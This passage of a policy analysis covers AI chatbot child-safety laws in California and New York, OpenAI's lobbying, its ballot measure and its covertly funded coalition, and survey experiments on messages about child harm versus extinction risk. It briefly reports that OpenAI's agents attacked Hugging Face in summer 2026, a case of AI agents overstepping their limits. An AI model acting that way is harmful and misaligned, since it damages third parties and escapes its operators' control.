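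The American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 in three months on over 90 digital advertisements about California politics, and more than two dozen of them attacked AB 1064 for taking tools away from students and teachers. A broader estimate by the advocacy group Tech Oversight California, reported by Futurism after the veto, put spending by technology companies and their allies at about $2.5 million.

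Several trade groups won changes to SB 243, a bill regulating companion chatbots, and then presented it as the sensible alternative to AB 1064. The head of the Chamber of Progress called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable", while the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics feared that parents would think it protected children when it didn't. This is the clearest case of the industry using a weak child-safety bill against a stronger one. The industry was not united, since TechNet still had concerns about SB 243 and the American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills.

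Trade groups have also challenged state laws in court. NetChoice and the CCIA brought the challenges to Texas and Florida laws that led to the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on social media, though those laws concerned the removal of users' posts, not child safety. NetChoice also challenged Mississippi's age-check law. Trade groups don't yet seem to have sued over a companion chatbot law. They may have had little reason to, since the CCIA endorsed SB 243 and the stricter laws in California and New York had not taken effect by early December 2026. New York's ban on flattery looks like an attractive target for a lawsuit once it takes effect, because the law doesn't define the term.

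Election spending puts pressure on legislators before they write any bills. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races with backing from Meta and Google, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given tens of millions of dollars to another super PAC, Leading the Future, which opposes state AI laws.

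### The rival ballot measures

Californians can bypass the legislature by collecting signatures to put a proposed law to the voters. Common Sense Media tried this in October 2025, soon after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, with a similar measure called the California Kids AI Safety Act. The act would have barred minors from any chatbot capable of erotic or sexually explicit conversation, let families sue, and banned students' smartphones in schools.

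Less than 24 hours after the veto of AB 1064, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults" from December. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, accused the company of putting profits before children's lives, in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Allowing erotica for adults is consistent with a promise to protect children, but it makes the promise depend on age checks. It also made Common Sense Media's measure more threatening to OpenAI, because a ban on minors using any chatbot *capable* of erotic talk might have covered ChatGPT as a whole.

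In December OpenAI proposed its own measure. It mostly repeated SB 243, which was already law, including the reminders every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Both measures included a provision that if voters approved both, only the one with more votes would take effect. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter measure by persuading voters to prefer a milder one that was also presented as protecting children. CalMatters reported that critics called the move manipulative. OpenAI could afford a long campaign. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful California measure that exempted them from giving drivers full employment benefits.

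On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, undergo independent audits and offer parental controls. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would also have banned advertising aimed at children and the sale of their data without a parent's consent, and barred chatbots from simulating romance with children.

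The merged measure no longer included the school smartphone ban, the ban on chatbots capable of erotic talk, or the right to sue. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reported that the Attorney General would enforce it through investigations and financial penalties. Removing the right to sue was probably the most valuable change for OpenAI, which families were already suing over suicides. It was also the change most likely to upset bereaved parents, who had told the Senate they wanted families to be able to sue.

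Both partners explained their reasons in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, valued Common Sense Media's credibility with parents and lawmakers, and said that trust was important for "the societal license to be able to operate". Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, cited polls in which large majorities of voters wanted stronger protection. He told Axios that ideally the legislature would quickly pass something similar and save the cost of a campaign.

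### Why other advocates objected

Other advocates objected to both the text and the way the two partners had agreed on it. In February 2026 the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California sent lawmakers a letter opposing the measure. They wrote that it would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections. They also argued that its definition of "severe harms" left out mental and emotional distress, which is central to the complaints about companion chatbots.

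John Bennett, who runs CITED, complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out the groups that had worked together on AB 1064. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he said advocates usually open with a demand that some people think is too strong, then bargain down. The merged measure instead started from a compromise with the company it would regulate. It would also have amended the state constitution, which Senator Steve Padilla warned would make it very hard to revise as the technology changed.

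Common Sense Media met the opposing groups in February, then put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature with OpenAI, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In March, a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. The coalition's letter said, "A company with this record does not get to write the rules" (EPIC, 2026).

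The objectors improved the result. Adam's Law, the bill that replaced the merged measure, gave families back a limited right to sue and can be amended by an ordinary vote. But Steyer's deal also contributed, because the bill kept the merged measure's audits, age checks and risk assessments.

### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the merged measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI*. The campaign ran through the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. Three OpenAI lawyers set up the coalition on 8 January, the day before the merger, according to Mysterium VPN's summary of a San Francisco Standard investigation.

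Emails to child-safety groups in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". In March the coalition wrote again, asking groups to endorse a list of policies such as age checks and limits on advertising to children. The Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, that neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned the company, and that some groups learned of the connection only after lending their names. At least two then left. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, quotes an unnamed leader who described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails misleading but did not call them lies. Josh Golin of Fairplay learned of the connection beforehand and declined to join.

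OpenAI's role was on the public record. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state on 22 January, lists the committee as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety". Newspapers had also covered the company's support for the measure. But a small charity that receives an email about children's safety doesn't usually search the state's campaign records. Even journalists could get the wrong impression. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* shows.

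Members of the coalition and an OpenAI executive told the Standard that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on children's safety with AI, according to the French article *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. That reply does not address the groups' question, which was why the emails had left out who was paying.

OpenAI had demanded more openness from its critics in 2025, when it subpoenaed Encode AI and other small groups that opposed its restructuring. It suspected that rivals or billionaires were funding them. Ann O'Leary said the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. O'Leary also signed the form that named OpenAI as the coalition's sponsor.

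### OpenAI's endorsement of Adam's Law

O'Leary then led OpenAI's talks with the three legislators who wrote Adam's Law. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes the talks as sometimes tense. OpenAI said its role was to explain how current models work and how chatbots differ from social media, with its endless feed. The company also said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

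In the last week of August, Sam Altman tried to speak to Newsom about the bill, according to a Politico report described in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week. On 28 August, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, and OpenAI's letter supporting the bill has the same date. The timing suggests that the amendment made the bill easier for OpenAI to support, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI asked for the change, since the trade groups had also objected to the lawsuits.

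The letter from OpenAI (2026) lists provisions that the company supports, including age checks, audits, crisis referrals and limits on advertising, but omits the right to sue and the two-hour daily limit. OpenAI praises the legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", which it says helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns. The law still leaves long-term memory off by default, so the company got only part of what it wanted. OpenAI also expects chances to "improve key provisions" while the state puts the law into effect, so it will probably seek amendments.

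Still, OpenAI accepted a right to sue that its January measure had removed. Common Sense Media says ChatGPT would also fail some of the new law's requirements.

### Meta, Google, Character.AI and Anthropic

The table compares OpenAI with four other companies.

| Company | Protection for minors | Response to proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teenage version of ChatGPT, parental controls | Opposed AB 1064, proposed a rival ballot measure, endorsed Adam's Law |
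| Meta | Parental controls, limits on chatbots for teenagers | Opposed AB 1064, took part in talks on Adam's Law, backs super PACs |
| Google | Stricter content rules for teenagers on Gemini | Helps fund a trade group that opposed AB 1064, took part in talks on Adam's Law, backs super PACs |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chats for under-18s | Argued in court that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' replies |
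| Anthropic | No users under 18 | Took part in talks on Adam's Law, escapes most of its duties |

Meta's largest changes came from its August 2026 settlement with the states. The Los Angeles Times reports that, besides the time limits, teenagers can choose a feed without personalised recommendations and turn off autoplay. Meta had spent years opposing legislation with similar requirements. The settlement does not cover its chatbots.

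Character.AI went further than other makers of companion apps by closing its main feature to minors. It had more to lose than the maker of a general assistant because companionship was its only product. But it acted only after several families had sued. Testers for New York's attorney general still recorded hundreds of harmful interactions on accounts registered to children.

Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18, which exempts it from only part of Adam's Law. It avoids the requirements for audits, default settings and parental controls. But National Law Review explains that every operator must determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, and that companies that exclude minors must publish a description of how they check. Forlini's report that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law by excluding minors therefore overstates the exemption. Excluding minors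 costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and professionals.

OpenAI and Pinterest publicly endorsed Adam's Law. But TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, said in July that it opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. A company can therefore endorse a bill while its trade association tries to weaken it, or stay silent and let the association take the blame.

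### Do companies back child-safety rules to head off broader ones?

Critics suspect that companies support modest child-safety rules to avoid stricter rules, which could be about either children or frontier AI.

There is good evidence that companies have used weak child-safety rules to oppose stronger ones. Trade groups did this with SB 243, and OpenAI did it with a ballot measure that copied SB 243 and could have cancelled a stricter measure. OpenAI also endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2026, but this was a small concession, since the bill's duty of care would probably not apply to ChatGPT. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), Golin welcomed the momentum but said the endorsement did nothing about "the myriad threats that OpenAI itself poses". The app store law that Meta prefers would likewise put most of the duty on other companies, Apple and Google.

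To support the suspicion about frontier AI, critics would need evidence that a company backed child-safety bills while opposing frontier AI bills, or offered to support one kind of bill in exchange for relief from the other. Evidence that a company supported both kinds, or accepted duties it did not yet meet, would weaken the suspicion.

OpenAI's conduct in 2025 doesn't fit the pattern. It was ordinary opposition to both child-safety and AI safety rules, with no sign of a trade between them. The company lobbied against AB 1064, a child-safety bill, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI says it worked consistently to weaken SB 53, an AI safety bill. Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported the goal behind a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

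In 2026 OpenAI supported both child-safety and frontier AI legislation. In May it endorsed Illinois's frontier law, including its mandatory outside audits. On 9 September it backed Adam's Law and three other California bills. Those three would create a framework for independent safety assessments, set standards for AI auditors, and make AI models follow federal screening rules against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Calvin, who has little reason to be generous to OpenAI because it subpoenaed him, told Politico that he had expected the company to push for Illinois to drop the audits. He called its approach there "a deliberate reset". OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so that incident can't explain the change, though it may explain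 the September endorsements.

Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism". Since Congress is deadlocked, OpenAI wants large states to pass matching laws that together work as a national standard, which would give the company one set of rules and a say in writing them. The frontier laws it has supported in California and New York impose little new liability and mostly require disclosure, so its support for both kinds of bill doesn't show that it favors strict ones. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, suspects that OpenAI also wants to limit competition. OpenAI wants federal safety rules to cover only the leading laboratories, and Nair argues that this protects them because small companies could not afford to comply. But small companies would be exempt from those rules, so the costs would fall on the leading laboratories.

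OpenAI's motives are probably mixed. It wants to reduce its exposure to lawsuits, keep teenagers as users and regain public trust, and some of its staff surely want to prevent more deaths. All of these motives could lead it to support a moderate child-safety law, and they explain the pattern better than a plan to distract legislators from frontier AI. Such a plan would make OpenAI's endorsement of audits in Illinois hard to explain.

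A milder version of the suspicion could still be true. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warns states against "mission creep" on frontier safety and wants federal experts to handle national security risks, but he names youth protection as an area where states should keep experimenting. Congress has not yet passed a frontier law, so under this division OpenAI could face new state laws on child safety while Congress does nothing about catastrophic risk. The federal carve-outs for children's laws would have had the same effect. Lehane also told Politico that AI safety laws in Republican states may put more emphasis on children than the laws he has supported in Democratic ones. If OpenAI helps to pass children's laws there and opposes audits or incident reporting for frontier models, there will be much better evidence for the suspicion than there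 is now.

### Common Sense Media as partner and critic

Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI, campaigned against it, tested its products and accepted money linked to it. The two produced AI guidelines and educational materials together before the ballot campaign. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic both help fund Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Accounts of the ballot campaign don't report a payment from OpenAI to Common Sense Media, and the $10 million was for promoting the measure.

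In its defence, Common Sense Media says it wrote the merged measure and OpenAI came round to supporting it. When CITED and Tech Oversight California objected, it said the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not answer their specific complaints. Steyer says he will use any political route that gets protections for children. The results partly support him, since OpenAI lobbied against Common Sense Media's bill in 2025 but had agreed to audits, age checks and a ban on simulated romance by January 2026. However, Common Sense Media gave up the right to sue before bargaining with legislators began, and it made that choice for families it had not consulted.

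The institute's harsh report on ChatGPT for Teens is better evidence of independence. It appeared less than a month after Common Sense Media and OpenAI had been on the same side over Adam's Law, and Oregon's attorney general cited it when he sued the company. Funding did not prevent this criticism, but it can still have subtler effects, such as on which products the institute tests next or how long it waits for a company to fix a problem before publishing.

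These ties will probably grow. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children, and said the money would support tools for measuring risks and opportunities, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Such tools need funding, and governments have been slow to provide it. But researchers who develop the tools with OpenAI's money may later have to use them to judge OpenAI's products.

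Fairplay has kept more distance from AI companies. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), Golin called OpenAI's April "blueprint" against AI-enabled child sexual exploitation "half-measures" that ignored a range of other harms. He wants parents, advocates and public health professionals to decide the rules without the industry. Legislatures are unlikely to exclude companies completely, and Common Sense Media's willingness to bargain probably gave it more influence over Adam's Law than Fairplay had. But Fairplay does not have to justify a deal with OpenAI to the families who wanted the right to sue.

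## What survey experiments say about child harm and extinction as messages

AI companies can outspend the groups that campaign against them, so those groups need to win over voters and decide what to tell them. AI safety groups can warn about extinction, the danger many of them care about most, or about the risks chatbots pose to teenagers, which their child-safety allies know best. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, recalls a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its case but could not act without public support. The story comes from a fundraising appeal, but politicians everywhere face the same pressure.

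A message can persuade people that a danger is real, make them care enough to act, or win their support for a particular law. Campaigners often cite a result about one of these effects as if it applied to the other two.

### Agreement, action and support for a law

Getting people to agree that AI could cause extinction is easier than getting them to act on it. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, for Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% called it somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought humans would probably lose control of AI. In the same month Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked another sample of Americans which messages would move them to act, and extinction came last. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe that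 AI may kill everyone and not know what to do about it.

Action is harder to measure because people who say they would write to a legislator may never do it, so a better study gives them something real to do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and jobs. They asked which policies respondents wanted and separately counted signatures on Change.org petitions.

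The ranking can change again when people are asked whether they support a law. In an older survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, respondents chose the top three AI priorities for their government, and the most popular was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. The broad word "dangerous" helped that option, and preventing extinction was a separate, less popular one. Still, voters may want their government to deal with catastrophic risk even if they would never join a campaign about it, so a low score for extinction as a rallying message is poor evidence that they would oppose a frontier AI law.

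Most polls measure agreement or worry, and some of the organisations that commission them have an interest in the answer:

- In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and 70% agreed with it. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same words in a student association's survey the next year, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).
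- In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, report that 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. But people ranked AI itself well below problems such as war and unemployment.
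- YouGov surveyed nearly 3,000 British adults for Diffusion and the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropy. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports overwhelming support for more active regulation.
- In May 2026 King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) published the university's own research, in which seven in ten Britons worried about AI's economic effects.
- Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults on 12–15 June 2026 for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security.

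The Seismic Foundation collected its figures on parents two months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so coverage of that case cannot explain them. The last Deltapoll interviews took place a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so none of these polls shows whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed opinion. Yahoo News could find out by repeating its 2025 question.

### Messages that make people want to act

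Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the strongest and the weakest as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important.

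Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children got the most consistent scores, which suggests the theme works however a campaigner phrases it. People without children ranked the theme second, and it did best among people over 65 with adult children. Focus groups gave another reason to campaign on children rather than jobs. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. They repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine when discussing children.

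Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This matters for AI safety groups because frontier AI could help people make biological weapons. The experiment is evidence against campaigning on extinction, but not against every message about frontier AI.

A forced choice can only rank messages against each other. It can't show how many people any of the 18 moved, because respondents did not have to do anything and no group went without messages for comparison. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and one line about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers want to mobilise the public and argue for doing so through everyday harms, so they had a stake in the result, although they also had to tell their own movement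 that its main message was its weakest.

Their explanation is more speculative than their ranking. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with dangers close to their own lives. They concede that they borrowed these theories from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the theories apply to messages about AI.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI's harms in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and measured their willingness to act. It registered its plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, and published the results in March 2026. The Lab's own summary, in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, ranks environmental damage first and extinction last.

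On the Lab's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the Lab probably scaled the others against it, so a score of 14 probably does not mean that 14% of readers would act. The trial did not test a separate argument about children and chatbots, so it has no score for child harm. Harm to relationships is the nearest category, but worrying about lonely adults differs from worrying about one's own child.

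More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing a petition in the middle of a survey takes little effort. The Lab also found that willingness to act was more closely associated with anger than with fear or anxiety. Bereaved parents' accounts of what companies knew could well make people angry, but the finding is an association, and people who get angry may already be more inclined to act.

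The Lab works on climate campaigns as well as AI, and its recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund, according to its funding pitch on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Randomisation makes the comparison between the written arguments fair, but a team that knows climate campaigning may write better arguments about the environment. The pitch listed the risk that messages that work in an experiment would fail to mobilise people outside it. For the environment, at least, there is evidence from outside experiments. Truthout reports that Seattle residents sent their council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. A planned data centre gives residents a local decision to fight over, and a chatbot bill gives parents a vote to lobby for, but extinction gives people nothing so specific to campaign on.

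Extinction came last in both the American and British studies, but that is the only result they share. Jobs ranked first in the United States and much lower in Britain, but the American participants were not offered an environmental message, so the two rankings are not directly comparable. The claim that child harm mobilises people therefore rests on one American experiment, although the polls of parents and the response to the lawsuits make it believable.

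Part of the effect may come from how people tell these stories. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased their concern, and stories about an identifiable person increased it more than statistical ones, apparently because they were more vivid. A campaigner on frontier AI risks could try the same approach with a story about, say, one patient in a hospital that a cyberattack has shut down. But this experiment measured concern, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues asked about action. They found that the theme mattered more than the style, and that vivid storytelling without a tangible risk did worse.

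### Whether one fear pushes out another

Critics such as Brian Chen have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They randomly assigned each participant to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions on existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep differences in writing from affecting the results. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was and how serious it would be.

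People who had read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, they also rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple testing. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, which is a fair reading of mixed results.

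*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, declaring that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured people's opinions shortly after they had read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results leave open whether talk of extinction takes funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from other harms. That could happen even if people worry about both, because a legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings.

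For the alliance, the more important question is the reverse, whether hearing about chatbots and teenagers makes people less concerned about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had most of what they needed to answer a version of it. One group read only about immediate harms, and a chart from the third experiment shows its ratings of catastrophic risk beside those of people who read nothing. But the article does not report a test of whether the two groups differed. The data are in a public archive, so another researcher could run that test with little effort.

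Even that would be an imperfect answer, because the immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi emphasise are bias, misinformation and job losses, not harm to children, and their fieldwork ended four months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether stories of child harm reduce concern about frontier risk, or to have tested whether people worry less about AI in general once their state has passed a chatbot law, which is the kind of displacement AI safety groups have most reason to fear.

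### From concern about children to support for frontier rules

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about AI will spread as it did with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They argue that anger over chatbot-linked suicides could similarly lead to the testing, audits and other procedures that both movements want. They call this spillover "not guaranteed" and warn that campaigns might stop at age restrictions, a possibility campaigners disagree about. Their experiment cannot show which outcome is more likely, because they did not ask respondents about any law.

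The researchers do offer some indirect evidence from Google searches. Worldwide searches for "AI suicide" jumped after the deaths of a Belgian man, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were reported in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025 respectively. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the third jump and then rose with it. But 44 attorneys general also wrote to the AI companies in the week the Raines sued, so the lawsuit was not the only reason regulation was in the news. The researchers caution that search data is volatile and does not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

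In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, people who read about existential risk also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, a small hint that concern about one risk can increase concern about another. In the third experiment, the effect was smaller and no longer significant after correction. The alliance also needs an effect in the other direction, with messages about everyday harms raising concern about extinction.

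A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a teenager's death, a cyberattack by an AI agent, or something unrelated. They could then describe two bills to everyone, one limiting companion chatbots for minors and one requiring audits for catastrophic risk. Asking whether people support the audit bill might reveal little, because a large majority may say yes whatever they have read. Researchers would learn more by letting each participant send a legislator one real message about either bill and recording which bill they chose.

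## Whether child-safety campaigns advance or displace frontier regulation

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence about displacement is what campaigners, legislators and companies have done. Many in the alliance hope that child-safety campaigns help frontier regulation, while sceptics fear that they take attention away from it. Both views are vague enough to fit almost any event unless they come with predictions.

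Signs that child-safety campaigns advance frontier regulation would include child-safety groups starting to support frontier bills, legislators copying provisions from one kind of law into the other, and frontier bills winning votes or signatures they would otherwise have lost. Signs of displacement would include legislators dropping or weakening a frontier bill after passing a chatbot law, and child-safety groups losing interest once they have their own law. The campaigns could advance frontier regulation in some states and displace it in others. They may also have made little difference to it.

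### Leicht's case against narrow fixes

*AI & Child Safety*, which Anton Leicht published soon after the Raines sued OpenAI, argued that child-safety campaigns displace frontier regulation. Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks politicians act on AI when it affects something voters already care about. He saw a teenager's death as one of those moments, and wanted legislators to use it to lay the foundations of federal law on frontier AI before the parties had settled their positions.

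He thought a law only about children would waste the political opportunity, writing that "whack-a-mole solutions gradually strip political salience from important issues." Children get around age checks or move to worse services. Once the checks are compulsory, a company can answer any tragedy by claiming that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school was at fault. The narrow law also takes the most shocking cases out of public view, while chatbots keep getting better at persuading everyone.

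Leicht predicted that AI companies would support narrow rules for this reason. OpenAI's first ballot measure, which mostly repeated SB 243, appeared within months and fits the prediction well.

Leicht's other points have held up less well. He was writing about age checks and parental controls because OpenAI had just promised them, but Adam's Law also requires risk assessments and audits, so a company can't satisfy it just by sorting users by age. As Leicht would have expected, OpenAI blamed Adam Raine for breaking its terms of use. But it did so before any California chatbot law had taken effect, which shows that companies can shift blame without a child-safety law.

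The weakest part of the displacement argument is its assumption that legislators have a fixed amount of attention and that each law uses up some of it. Some legislators move on after a bill passes, but others become specialists. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, also chaired the committee that approved both of California's main frontier bills.

Leicht instead favoured private regulators, licensed by the government, that would compete to find good ways of meeting safety goals set by legislators. He thought this approach promising for near-term harms "rather than long-term risks", and admitted that he didn't know exactly what policy he wanted. If legislators had followed his advice, they might have passed a law about persuasive chatbots that did nothing about biological weapons.

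### The charge that child safety is a way in

Dean Ball made nearly the opposite complaint in *On AI and Children* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Ball accepts that legislators are broadly sensible to focus on children, whose minds are more vulnerable than adults'. He objects to sweeping claims, such as that chatbots are causing a major decline in children's mental health, and to people who exploit the confusion. He writes that some of them are fighting a wider war against AI and see child safety as "a useful entry point".

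The passage names nobody, which makes the charge hard to check. AI safety groups are obvious suspects, but if they were using children in this way, they should be prominent in the chatbot campaigns. Of the main groups, only Encode AI appears on the official supporters' lists for AB 1064 and Adam's Law. Support has more often gone the other way, with child-safety groups backing frontier bills. ParentsTogether Action backed SB 1047 a month before Megan Garcia filed the first prominent chatbot lawsuit, citing pre-release testing and whistleblower protection among its reasons.

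A campaigner's wider aim doesn't make a narrower complaint false. Leicht wrote that if child safety leads to a general debate about AI, "I'll be happy to take it". This is roughly what Ball describes, except that Leicht was open about it. The charge becomes serious when the wider aim leads campaigners to misdescribe a bill, as seems to have happened in New York.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

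The official list of SB 1047's supporters in June 2024 included no child-safety groups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists more than 50 supporters of the successor bill, including at least ten groups that work mainly for children or young people, such as Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action, Design It For Us and the Children's Advocacy Institute. The committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53*, shows that Common Sense Media was already a supporter in July 2025, so the Raines' lawsuit in August can't explain the group's decision to support the bill. The change between the two bills is good evidence that frontier regulation gained allies.

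There is much less evidence that the allies changed the outcome. The Legislature had passed SB 1047 without most of them, and Governor Gavin Newsom was the obstacle. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* gives other reasons he might sign SB 53: the bill drew on a report he had commissioned, left out SB 1047's most controversial provision, and had Anthropic's support.

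The new allies also did not prevent the bill from being weakened. According to the committee, late amendments removed independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and ended whistleblower protection for contractors. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions, so a few may have been supporting a stronger bill than the one Newsom received.

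Newsom signed the frontier bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 and vetoed a children's bill, AB 1064, two weeks later. The simplest displacement story predicts the reverse, with Newsom signing a children's bill and using it as an excuse to veto the frontier bill. Nearly 70 organisations were backing AB 1064 by the time he vetoed it, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025), so broad support wasn't enough to get it signed. In his veto message, he cited SB 243, a weaker children's law, to justify rejecting AB 1064. SB 53 may also have made the veto easier by letting him show that he was willing to regulate AI, though he didn't give that as a reason.

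New York's RAISE Act requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans. The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025 with support from youth activists, according to Accountable Tech (2025). Six months later Governor Kathy Hochul still hadn't signed it, and more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children, urged her to sign it without changes in a letter organised by ParentsTogether and the Tech Oversight Project (2025). The parents compared AI with social media, as supporters of SB 53 had done. They wrote that the bill would make companies hold back any system with a catastrophic flaw, "such as an AI model that encourages self-harm in minors".

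That was almost certainly wrong. The RAISE Act concerned disasters, such as biological weapons and large-scale automated crime, and the California committee found that the act defined these risks much as SB 53 did. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm would fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe under both SB 53 and Utah's HB 286. The letter is the closest match in the record to Ball's complaint, although neither of its organisers is an AI safety group.

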